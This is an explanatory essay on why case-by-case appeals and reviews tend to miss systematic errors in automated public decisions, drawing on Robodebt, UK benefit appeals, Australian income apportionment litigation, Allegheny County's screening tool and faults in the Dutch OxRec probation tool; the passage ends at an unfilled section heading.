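# Systematic errors in automated decisions and why case-by-case review misses them

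## How automated decisions are reviewed, and the argument in outline

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a rule, formula or model makes, or largely settles, in the same way for many people. Public agencies use them to award benefits, set tax bills and issue penalties. Lenders use them to approve or refuse credit, and employers use them to sift job applications. A person who thinks a decision is wrong can usually ask someone to look at it again. Some organisations also have a member of staff approve each decision before it takes effect. Both are forms of case-by-case review, in which the reviewer looks at one decision at a time and can change only that decision.

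A flaw in an automated system recurs in every case it touches. A program that misreads a certain kind of payslip will misread every payslip of that kind until someone corrects the program. Appeals and reviews examine one case at a time, and lawyers have long doubted whether they can catch such mistakes. The doubt grew after Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded welfare debts and ran for more than three years before a court challenge ended it (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

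### What counts as an automated decision

Automated decisions need not involve artificial intelligence. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, covers software that follows predefined rules as well as software that learns from data. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation. An agency may code rules that officials wrote by hand, such as the income limit for a benefit. An examining body may train a program on essays graded by teachers so that it reproduces their judgement. Or a lender may search its repayment records for patterns that no official wrote down and use them to decide who gets a loan. Even hand-written rules can be coded wrongly. A programmer may misread the policy or guess what it means where it is vague, and the software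 then applies that reading to everybody.

Many systems score a person or flag a case and leave the decision to an official. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation", and the EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendation. Such decisions fall under the definition even though an official signs them, because the system has largely settled them before the official sees them.

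The law often defines automated decisions more narrowly. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has special provisions for significant decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement", which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, narrows the category further. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a payment system that rejects cards the business chose not to accept makes no decision of its own, because a human set the rule beforehand.

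Agencies sometimes favour narrow wording too. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said it made no automated decisions and automated only rules-based processing steps. JUSTICE replied that the automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in the decisions. These distinctions matter a good deal for a person's legal rights but much less for repeated errors, because a faulty rule or processing step repeats its errors just as dependably as a faulty model does.

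### Who reviews a decision, and with what

British benefits are a convenient example because a claimant can go through every common form of review. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) lists internal review, appeals to tribunals, complaints to an ombudsman and judicial review. If an organisation requires a person to sign off on decisions, that happens before any of these.

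Sign-off begins when the organisation's own procedure sends a case to an officer, without anyone having to complain. The officer sees the system's score or recommendation and whatever case data the organisation has chosen to display, and can accept or change the outcome for that person. For the ICO to count this involvement as meaningful, the officer must act before the decision takes effect, have the authority and training to change it, and consider the relevant data in every case. Occasional spot checks do not qualify, because some decisions would then go out with no human involvement. Practice can fall well short of this standard. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, unclear guidance and, in some instances, local managers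 who prohibited overrides.

Internal reconsideration begins when a claimant asks for it. In the British benefits system it is called mandatory reconsideration, because most claimants must go through it before they can appeal. In most cases they have a month to ask, according to the government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*. They must explain which part of the decision is wrong and why, and they can send evidence that the office does not yet have, such as payslips, bank statements or medical reports. The office that made the decision then looks at the whole claim again. A different decision maker does this, according to *Challenging Department for Work and Pensions benefit decisions*, an advice page from the charity Turn2us. The award can rise, fall, stop or stay the same. Carney describes a similar step in Australia, where the law requires a review by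 an authorised officer before a welfare case can go to a tribunal.

A claimant who is still dissatisfied can appeal to a tribunal, usually within a month of the reconsideration notice. A judge and one or two experts, all independent of government, decide the case. According to *Appeal a benefit decision*, they ask the claimant about his or her condition or circumstances at the hearing. The papers they see concern only that claimant. *The Tribunal Procedure (First-tier Tribunal) (Social Entitlement Chamber) Rules 2008* require the agency to send any written record of the decision, any statement of reasons, and copies of all the relevant documents it holds. Turn2us' *First Tier Tribunal appeals process* describes the papers as the claimant's forms and evidence, and an explanation of how the office reached its decision and under which law. The rules do not list the program's code or figures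 on how the agency has treated similar claims.

The tribunal has wide powers within that one case. In the Upper Tribunal's *TR & Anor v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2025), a three-judge panel held that the lower tribunal must decide such an appeal afresh and on its full merits, as if it were the minister on the day of the original decision. It can therefore replace a refusal with an award, but it need not consider any issue that the appeal does not raise. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal works in much the same way, though Carney adds that it normally applies government policy unless the individual case gives strong reasons not to.

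Higher levels of review consider questions of law. A claimant can take a case to the Upper Tribunal on the ground that the first tribunal got the law wrong. In *TR*, the panel found errors of law in both cases, set the decisions aside and sent the cases back to fresh tribunals. Judicial review also requires someone to bring a claim. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that a judge examines whether a public body reached its decision lawfully. The judge does not substitute their own view of the right decision, and the body may make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

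Legal rulings can still affect people who were not parties to the case. Two earlier Upper Tribunal rulings on a disability benefit prompted the government to review past decisions, and one of the two appeals in *TR* arose from that review.

### A running example

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year by computer and, for simplicity, that its only mistakes are wrongful refusals. Three thousand of these mistakes are unrelated, with causes such as a mistyped date of birth, a lost letter or a garbled scan.

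Another 1,000 errors come from a single flaw in the code. Two thousand of the claimants are paid every four weeks, and the program overstates their income when it converts their wages to a monthly figure. The inflated figure is above the income limit for 1,000 of them, so the program wrongly refuses their claims. The overstatement doesn't change the result for the other 1,000.

Seven hundred people appeal, and the agency shares the appeals among 50 reviewers.

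| Type of decision | Decisions in the year | Appeals | Appeals per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 3,000 | 300 | 10 |
| Errors from the coding flaw | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 96,000 | 350 | 0.4 |
| All decisions | 100,000 | 700 | 0.7 |

Each reviewer receives 14 appeals on average, one of which results from the flaw. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they overturn 350 of the 700. The overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, is then 50%, although only 4% of the agency's decisions are wrong. Fifty of the people harmed by the flaw get their benefit, and the other 950 do not.

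### The argument

The doubt about individual review rests partly on an older division in American law between hearings and public rulemaking. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron describes how the two compensated for each other's limits. One person could contest a decision at a hearing, and many people could help settle policy through rulemaking. Citron argues that automated systems blur the two, because the code that settles one person's claim also acts as a rule for every similar claim, whether or not anyone debated it as a rule.

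Gontarz (2023) later observed that correcting an error in one case does not fix a problem that might be systemic. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas reviewed 71 US court dockets on benefit algorithms and concluded that the errors were not isolated glitches and that troubleshooting after the fact would not be enough.

Set out premise by premise, the argument runs like this:

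1. The flaw repeats. A systematic error comes from a feature of the system, so the program overstates a four-weekly wage every time it processes one.
2. One file rarely shows it. A reviewer may find that the income figure in a file is wrong, but the papers seldom reveal whether a typing slip or the program produced it.
3. The cases that reach review are few and unrepresentative. Reviewers in the example see 700 decisions out of 100,000, all of them decisions that somebody chose to contest, and people whom the flaw harmed appeal half as often as people with scattered errors.
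4. Relief stops at the case. The reviewer can grant the claim on the desk, and the program goes on to refuse the next one like it.
5. Reviewers often share the source of the error. They may work from the same income figure, the same guidance or the same software as the original decision, and so arrive at the same wrong answer.

The conclusion is that an agency cannot rely on case-by-case review to find the flaw.

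That claim is about reliability. A reviewer may happen to get two four-weekly cases in one week, notice the shared error and call the programmers, but no one can count on this happening. The premises also apply to different stages of the process. If reviewers rely on the same faulty figure as the program, they may uphold the refusal, and then the agency has no record of a mistake. If they spot the wrong figure, they still have to realise that other files contain it. The limit on relief matters after that, because a reviewer who has corrected one case has finished the job and doesn't need to ask about the rest. Even in the best version of the example, where all 50 appeals from the flaw succeed, the corrections are spread among people who may never compare them.

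Some specialists expect more from individual challenges. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024), a set of recommendations for the US government, calls the ability to contest a decision a valuable way to discover systemic errors. It also advises agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. This requires counting challenges across many cases, which is a different task from deciding each one well.

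People who make this argument usually add a separate claim, that the flaw could be found by aggregate monitoring, which means measuring many decisions at once to detect patterns that no single case shows. In the example, the flaw raises the refusal rate across the whole caseload by one percentage point, which a manager might easily attribute to a change in who applied that year. But it raises the rate by fifty points among claimants on four-weekly pay, which an analyst comparing refusal rates by pay interval would find hard to overlook.

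This claim needs separate support, because showing that appeals miss errors does not show that monitoring would find them. An agency that never recorded how often employers pay its claimants could not make the comparison, and its analysts might miss the flaw entirely, as its reviewers did.

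## Systematic and idiosyncratic error defined

A systematic error comes from a feature of the system and recurs whenever a case has the characteristics that trigger it. The people whose cases have those characteristics are the affected group. An idiosyncratic error comes from something particular to one case or one moment, so we learn little about other cases from finding it. In the running example, the program's overstatement of four-weekly wages is a systematic error that leads to a wrong refusal whenever the claimant's true income is just under the limit. The mistyped dates of birth, lost letters and garbled scans are idiosyncratic errors.

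We can tell the two kinds of error apart by imagining a second claimant in exactly the same circumstances. If the first claimant was refused because they are paid every four weeks, the program will refuse the second too. If the first was refused because a clerk mistyped their date of birth, the second will almost certainly get the benefit, because the clerk will probably type the date correctly. Rerunning the original file would not distinguish the two kinds of error, because the file contains the wrong date and would produce the same refusal.

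Some errors are partly systematic and partly idiosyncratic. If a cramped form makes clerks mistype long surnames twice as often as short ones, each slip is still a matter of chance, but the form causes the higher rate. About half the slips in long surnames are then systematic, though no one can identify which ones.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians draw a related distinction between bias and variance. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, explains it with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent, and anyone who had seen the first five could predict roughly where a sixth would land. A noisy team's shots scatter all round the bull's-eye, and the first five are almost no help in predicting the next.

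The arithmetic is short. Let e be the error in a decision, meaning the amount the agency decided minus the amount that was right. Over a set of decisions, the bias b is the average of e, and the variance v is the average of (e − b)². The mean squared error, a common measure of total inaccuracy, is the average of e². Then:

mean squared error = b² + v

To see why, write each error as b + (e − b) and square it, which gives b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)². The middle term averages to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. If four awards are each $10 too high, the bias is 10 and the variance is 0. If their errors are instead +10, −10, +10 and −10, the bias is 0 and the variance is 100. The mean squared error is 100 in both cases.

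Systematic and idiosyncratic error are both properties of a set of judgements. A single shot has no scatter, and its distance from the bull's-eye could come from a bent sight or an unsteady hand. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman said that nobody can identify noise in a particular judgement but that people can recognise bias in one, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman. He was using "bias" there for a psychological mechanism, but in the same interview he also defined it as the average of error. In that second sense, nobody can identify either bias or noise from one decision. Even in the hiring example, an observer has to know why the employer refused her, and the refusal alone doesn't show that.

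Scatter is easier to measure than bias. An organisation can give the same case to several employees in the same job and compare their answers, without knowing which answer is right. Kahneman called this a noise audit. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. A program that always gives the same answer to the same file would show no scatter in such an audit, however wrong the answer was. To measure its bias, someone has to find out the right answers.

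### Why the choice of group matters

The result of the calculation depends on which decisions go into the average. In the running example, count a wrongful refusal as 1 and a correct decision as 0. Leaving aside the few scattered errors among four-weekly earners, the figures are:

| Set of decisions | Number | Bias | Bias squared | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0384 | 0.04 |
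| Four-weekly earners | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Four-weekly earners just under the income limit | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The figures in the top row, which covers all claims, would be the same if the 1,000 errors from the flaw had come from 1,000 more lost letters instead. Variance makes up 96% of the mean squared error in that row, so an analyst who looked only there might conclude that nearly all the agency's mistakes were bad luck. In the bottom row, the program is wrong every time, so there is no variance.

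So "systematic" always means systematic for some group. But anyone can make an error look systematic by choosing the group after the event. The agency may have failed every person whose letter went missing, but that grouping is no use for predicting who will be next. For the definition to be useful, a case must have the triggering characteristics independently of the mistake, such as how often an employer pays or the day on which a claim arrived.

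### Errors that come in batches

A systematic error also changes how the total number of mistakes varies from year to year. Suppose an agency makes n decisions, each with probability p of being wrong, and the correlation between errors in any two decisions is r. The correlation is 0 if an error in one decision says nothing about the other, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is np whatever the correlation. The variance of that number is:

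np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Each of the n decisions contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, which gives np(1 − p) in total. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different decisions also contributes a covariance of rp(1 − p). Adding the two sums gives the formula.

With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the agency should expect 100 errors. If the errors are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10, so in most years the agency will make between 80 and 120 errors. If r is 0.01 instead, the term in square brackets rises from 1 to 100.99, the variance rises to about 9,998, and the standard deviation rises to about 100.

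A correlation of 0.01 is nearly negligible when comparing two files. If the first decision is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong rises from 1% to about 2%. But 10,000 decisions make almost 50 million pairs, and the small correlations add up. Such a correlation could arise if the agency installed new software every year and one version in ten contained a serious flaw. In the nine good years, the error rate would be 0.67%, or about 67 mistakes a year. In the bad year, it would be 4%, or 400 mistakes. The long-run average would still be 100 mistakes a year, although no single year would have about that many.

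Measured correlations between models' errors depend on what the analyst takes into account. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines whether different AI models make the same mistakes. One of its datasets contains the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Under earlier researchers' methods, the models agreed much more than their accuracy would explain. When Jo and colleagues accounted for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess disappeared, and some of the correlations became slightly negative.

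A second experiment, however, found hardly any correlation among 40 closely related models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A mistake common to all 40 made the case look difficult, so the method attributed the shared failure to the case. The correlation appeared once the experiment included models of other types.

Those experiments compare many models on the same questions, whereas the formula above concerns one system's decisions about many people, but the same difficulty arises. An analyst who knows about the flaw and who is on four-weekly pay can predict each wrongful refusal and has no correlation left to explain, while the same refusals look correlated to an analyst who knows neither. A figure for r therefore means little unless the analyst states what has already been allowed for. This r also differs from the correlation between a decision maker's errors and those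 of the reviewer who checks the work.

### Unfair bias, arbitrariness and systemic issues

In everyday speech, a biased system treats a group unfairly, usually one defined by something like race or sex. Statistical bias doesn't require this kind of unfairness. Nobody is prejudiced against people on four-weekly pay, but the flaw still affects every one of them with an income just under the limit. If most of those affected were women, the flaw might also be bias in the everyday sense.

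A system can also be unfair without making errors by its own standard. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, points out that algorithms do not use mental shortcuts and so can reduce cognitive biases, but can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs or the outcome they predict reflects it. A program that accurately predicts the decisions of prejudiced managers has little error against the target its designers chose, but that target reflects the managers' prejudice.

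Whether a decision is arbitrary depends on the reasons for it, so arbitrary decisions can produce either systematic or idiosyncratic errors. If a hiring program learns to reject graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to do badly, its criterion is arbitrary, and the errors are systematic because the program applies it to every graduate of that college. A recruiter who rejects one application because of a bad mood is just as arbitrary, but the error is idiosyncratic. Many systematic errors are not arbitrary, since agencies often adopt a rough approximation for good practical reasons and find that it goes wrong for the same people every time.

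"Systemic issue" is a legal term in Australia. According to Kyrou (2026), a judge and President of the country's Administrative Review Tribunal, the issue must be common to a number of decisions, harm the people concerned, and arise because an agency repeatedly applies a policy, practice or reading of the law. The President can report such issues to ministers. The term overlaps largely, but not completely, with systematic error. A flaw that causes overpayments but never leads to a debt would not qualify, because it harms none of the people concerned. An agency that regularly decides too late may have a systemic issue even if every decision is right.

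### Hard cases

Suppose a program fails on any surname with an apostrophe, and only one claimant that year has such a name. The data contain one error and no pattern, but the error is still systematic because the program will fail again on the next such name. An error is systematic if the system would repeat it in similar cases, however many have occurred so far. Statistics are little help with a single case, so the agency would do better to test the program with invented names.

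A bad data feed raises the opposite difficulty, because one cause produces errors that look unrelated. Suppose a supplier sends a file of earnings in which every figure has slipped down a row, so that each claimant is recorded with the previous person's wages. Some claimants receive too much and others too little, and the program flags a few for fraud. The average error may be close to zero. The errors are still systematic, even if the fault lasts only one morning, because a person who finds one of them learns a lot about every other claim in that morning's file. The affected group is everyone in the file whose wages differ from those of the person listed above them.

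The hardest case is a repeated practice whose lawfulness is disputed. An agency may do the same thing 100,000 times, a tribunal may find it unlawful, and a higher court may then find it lawful. Something similar happened in Australia.

### The income apportionment dispute

Centrelink, which pays Australian welfare benefits, reduces many payments when a claimant has earned income in the same fortnight. Before December 2020, the law required income to be counted in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Pay periods often spanned two benefit fortnights, and payslips often did not show which days a person had worked. Centrelink therefore used income apportionment, in which officials divided the pay by the number of days in the pay period and assigned each day's share to the fortnight in which that day fell. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other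 Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* later set out this method step by step. Robodebt used a different method, averaging income figures for a whole year.

In *Lessons in lawfulness*, Anderson (2023) reported that an investigation by his office, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that Centrelink had apportioned income unlawfully since at least 2003, and stopped only when an unrelated change in the law took effect on 7 December 2020. The practice could lead to underpayments as well as overpayments. About 100,000 actual or potential debts were suspected of being affected, and Anderson thought that more people might be affected. The title of Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) gives a much larger figure.

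According to *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (Kyrou, 2024), the Department of Social Services used another rule for these old debts from about mid-2022. If the evidence did not show when a person had earned the money, the department counted it in the fortnight the person received it. Matthew Chaplin, who had worked casual shifts at a grocery store while on youth allowance, argued that such income could not count at all. His case became a test case under the pseudonym FTXB.

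In August 2024 the tribunal rejected both readings. It held that Chaplin earned each week's pay on the Sunday, when he became entitled to it. The department paused most outstanding cases while Chaplin appealed, but still applied its own reading where claimants asked for a decision. In 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court held that the tribunal had been wrong, because Chaplin earned his wages on the days he worked, but a majority left the debt in place. In the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), all five judges accepted the department's reading.

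One of Chaplin's payslips shows how the methods differ. He earned $473.55 in the week from Monday 4 August to Sunday 10 August 2014, and his employer paid him on Thursday 14 August. One benefit fortnight ended during that work week, on Wednesday 6 August, and the next began the following day.

| Method | Income counted in the fortnight ending 6 August | Income counted in the fortnight starting 7 August |
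|---|---|---|
| Apportionment | $202.95 | $270.60 |
| Department's later rule | $0 | $473.55 |
| Tribunal's reading in FTXB | $0 | $473.55 |
| Chaplin's argument | $0 | $0 |

Suppose he had worked all his hours from Monday to Wednesday. Apportionment would then understate his income by $270.60 in the first fortnight and overstate it by $270.60 in the second. If he had worked only from Thursday onwards, it would overstate his income by $202.95 in the first fortnight and understate it by the same amount in the second. Either way the errors in income cancel, although the payment for each fortnight may be wrong. Apportionment can therefore have an average error of zero and still repeatedly assign income to the wrong fortnight.

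The department's later rule and the tribunal's reading assigned the same amounts to the same fortnights, so Chaplin's debt was $806.16 under either. An agency can therefore apply a disputed interpretation thousands of times, and in some of those cases the debt will be the same whichever interpretation is used.

The courts did not approve income apportionment. The High Court upheld the rule that the department adopted afterwards, and Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), published five days after that ruling, still describes apportionment as unauthorised. In December 2025, Parliament provided that past decisions were not invalid merely because officials had used apportionment, but this protection does not extend to Robodebt.

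The dispute shows that whether a practice is systematic is a separate question from whether it is an error. Whether an agency repeats a practice is a matter of fact that no court judgment changes, but whether the practice is an error depends on a standard, and here the standard changed. The department's later rule looked like a systematic error after FTXB, but after *Chaplin* it was a correct reading of what the law had required all along. The Ombudsman found apportionment unlawful and a statute then made it valid, although it can still assign wages to a fortnight in which nobody earned them. While a question like this is open, "repeated practice" is a safer description than "systematic error".

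The High Court held that income belongs in the earliest fortnight in which the official can be satisfied that the person earned, derived or received it. It rejected the view of a dissenting Full Court judge that the law must give a "single correct answer" whatever evidence the official had. Two people who worked identical shifts might therefore be entitled to different payments if only one of them kept timesheets. Anyone measuring errors under such a law has to compare each decision with the right answer on the available evidence, which does not always match what actually happened.

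### When the same people lose every time

The best-known argument that a systematic error is worse than the same number of scattered ones comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who wrote about hiring and lending in 2022. They begin by arguing that arbitrariness is not the problem, because a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody unless the employer has broken a promise or acted on something like race. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason mostly hurts her own business, and she has no duty to the applicant to run it well.

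Creel and Hellman argue that a screening tool's errors are more serious when many employers share them. Every tool misjudges some qualified people, who can try elsewhere if each employer uses a different one. But if most employers use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, most of them reject the same people. Creel and Hellman call such systems "algorithmic leviathans", according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). In their view, shutting someone out of most jobs or loans must be justified because it seriously damages that person's life. An arbitrary criterion doesn't justify it, and even one that makes money for employers may not. They recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by choosing at random among several good models each time.

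Later research gives the worry some empirical support. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues devised a measure of how far separate systems exclude the same people, and their work suggests that shared components increase this overlap.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm may change who is left without a job, but does not increase the number of people left without one. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work however many algorithms the employers use. They also give an example with three candidates and two firms. If the firms share one ranking, a given candidate ends up jobless in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the same candidate ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance is one in three in both cases.

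This reply is good for jobs but weak for benefits, because it assumes a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a set score, a person would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. They object only that this assumes extra jobs. Welfare benefits have no fixed number of places, since everyone who qualifies is entitled to be paid. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 5% of eligible claimants purely by chance. An eligible person who applies three times has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused every time. But someone who is paid every four weeks and earns just under the income limit will be refused every time for as long as the flaw remains.

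Creel and Hellman's argument also needs adjusting for benefit decisions, because they were writing about decisions for which no law sets the criteria. Benefit law sets them, so even one wrongful refusal wrongs the claimant, and choosing randomly among models would be an odd remedy for someone who is owed a definite sum.

Another defence of uniformity is that it makes mistakes easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to detect and remove, because the results follow directly from its rankings. Once someone has found the flaw in the running example, a programmer can correct the wage conversion and rerun the 2,000 stored claims, which will reveal all 1,000 wrongful refusals. No single correction would reveal the 3,000 scattered errors. Randomising would lose this advantage by spreading the flaw's effects over people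 with nothing obvious in common.

I think that is right about stopping an error, but income apportionment shows how much harder it can be to undo one.

The change in the law ended the practice for every new payment on the same day. For old debts, officials needed to know which days people had worked, and payslips like Chaplin's did not show this. Anderson found that the agencies had put about 13,000 reviews on hold while their lawyers disagreed about the correct method. The agencies instructed staff to recalculate an old debt only if the claimant asked, which he considered inappropriate.

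Most of those debts may never be corrected individually. Under the Department of Social Services' *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026), people can instead apply for a payment of up to $600 for each eligible debt. The department's *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* gives a median affected debt of $330 and an average debt age of 19 years.

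## What a single case can and cannot reveal

The argument's second premise is that one file rarely shows a systematic error. How well this holds depends on what a reviewer must compare the automated result with to find the error. Other facts about the same person may be enough to show that a score is wrong. If the score looks plausible, finding the error may require checking the program against its specification, the document that sets out what it should calculate. Some flaws pass even that check because the program does what its designers intended. Finding those requires comparing groups of people.

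### Wrong scores that staff could contradict

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help. The tool draws on county records about everyone connected with a call, including records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child it estimates the probability of removal from the home and the probability of another call to the hotline. It converts both into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

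For a time, some of those scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros in place of the correct counts and yes-or-no facts about a family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment, since it would have been unethical to introduce the errors deliberately. They recalculated the scores for calls between August 2016 and December 2017 and compared them with the scores that workers had seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation and calls with no score, which left 11,802. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones. Some of the differences arose because the facts on file change as a case develops, not because of the fault.

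Workers partly corrected for the wrong scores. They sent 66% of all calls with the mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations largely supported these decisions. In the same band, more than half of the investigations that followed an underestimate led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at correcting for scores that were too high, except in the top band.

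They could do this because they had more than the score to rely on. They heard the call, could look up the correct history in the county's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired later would do as well.

Correcting individual decisions is different from finding the fault, and the study does not show that one led to the other. It reports that the fault was discovered some time after the tool went into use, but not who discovered it or how. The overrides were hard to interpret as evidence of a fault because workers had to consider more than risk and were free to disagree with an accurate score. They closed 34% of all calls with the mandatory label and 43% of those where the label was mistaken. A supervisor who saw a worker override the label would have had little reason to suspect the database, since an ordinary difference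 of opinion explained the override just as well.

The screen also did not show workers the tool's inputs. A worker could think 12 was too low for a family with a long history, but could not see that the tool had entered the history as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the values it used. They add that workers might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

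### A swapped formula in Dutch probation

Dutch probation officers write reports advising prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people. From 2018 they used OxRec, a tool developed at the University of Oxford, for every report. It uses thirteen facts about a person, such as age, sex, income and drug use, to calculate the chance of reoffending within one year and within two. For offences of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high. In 2023 and 2024 officers used it about 43,500 times a year.

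In 2025 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security read the source code. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), or "Risky use of algorithms", describes three faults that had been in the software since 2018:

- The program applied the formula for detained people to people who were not detained, and the other way round. This raised the estimates for people outside detention and lowered them for people inside.
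- The parameter for drug problems, which sets how much drug use adds to the risk of any new offence, was 0.512. The published model has 0.571.
- The program treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained at all. This did no further damage, because the swap then gave them the formula for detained people, which was the right one.

The tool also deliberately departed from the original model. The Dutch version left out migration background to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity. It also left out severe mental illness, because the data for the Dutch validation study did not include it. The software therefore calculated everyone's risk as if nobody had a condition such as psychosis, and underestimated the risk for people who did. For eleven of the thirteen remaining variables, the Dutch definitions differed from the original model's. For example, someone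 who looked after children at home counted as employed, whereas the original definition required paid work.

An officer probably could not have noticed the error in the drug parameter from a single case. OxRec comes from a Cox regression, a model in which a parameter β multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^β. Entering 0.512 instead of 0.571 therefore multiplies the rate by e^(0.512 − 0.571), or about 0.94. If we ignore the other faults and the tool's adjustment to Dutch reoffending rates, a drug user whose correct risk is 40% has an accumulated rate of −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. The error lowers this to about 0.48, which gives a risk of 1 − e^(−0.48), or about 38%.

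Both figures fall in the medium category, and an officer could not learn which was right by interviewing the person. Waiting to see whether the person reoffends would not help either, because either outcome is compatible with both figures. Even among 3,000 such people, the share who reoffend would often differ from the true risk by a percentage point through chance alone.

The swap had larger effects. To estimate the combined result, the Inspectorate calculated the risk for each of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers twice, once with the correct model and once with the probation services' version. The category for general reoffending differed in about 21% of combinations, and was too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, the category differed in about 6%.

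These percentages include the effect of the two missing variables. They come from a simulation that counts every possible combination once, however rare it is among real people, so they are not shares of the people officers assessed. The Inspectorate's press release, which the Dutch site Security Management republished, obscured this distinction by stating that about a quarter of the advice had involved a wrong estimate of risk.

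Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, thinks the Inspectorate overstated the problem. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he attributed the errors to the local software, in which the original developers had no part. He also cited his own simulation of 100,000 people, in which predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Inspectorate's figures. The average difference can be small even when many people change risk category, if most estimates barely move and some move a lot, or if overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

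Neither simulation shows what happened to any actual person. The Inspectorate did not study how the errors affected officers' advice or the sentences that followed. The government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), maintains that nobody can now establish these effects, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. The probation services corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and suspended their use of OxRec on 12 February 2026.

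Officers could depart from the tool if they gave reasons. Their final judgement matched its result in 78% of cases, which implies roughly 9,600 disagreements a year. Judges also saw the estimates, and 97 published rulings mention them, yet the faults went unnoticed for years. The ministry learned the nature and scale of the problems from the Inspectorate's investigation, according to the parliamentary questions and answers in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026).

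An officer who disagreed with OxRec could easily explain the disagreement, because the officer knew the person and OxRec used only thirteen facts about them. The software displayed the percentage and the category, but not the parameters. An officer who thought a prisoner's estimate was too low could improve the report by saying so, but nothing in the case indicated that OxRec had used a formula meant for somebody else.

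### A bias that appears only between groups

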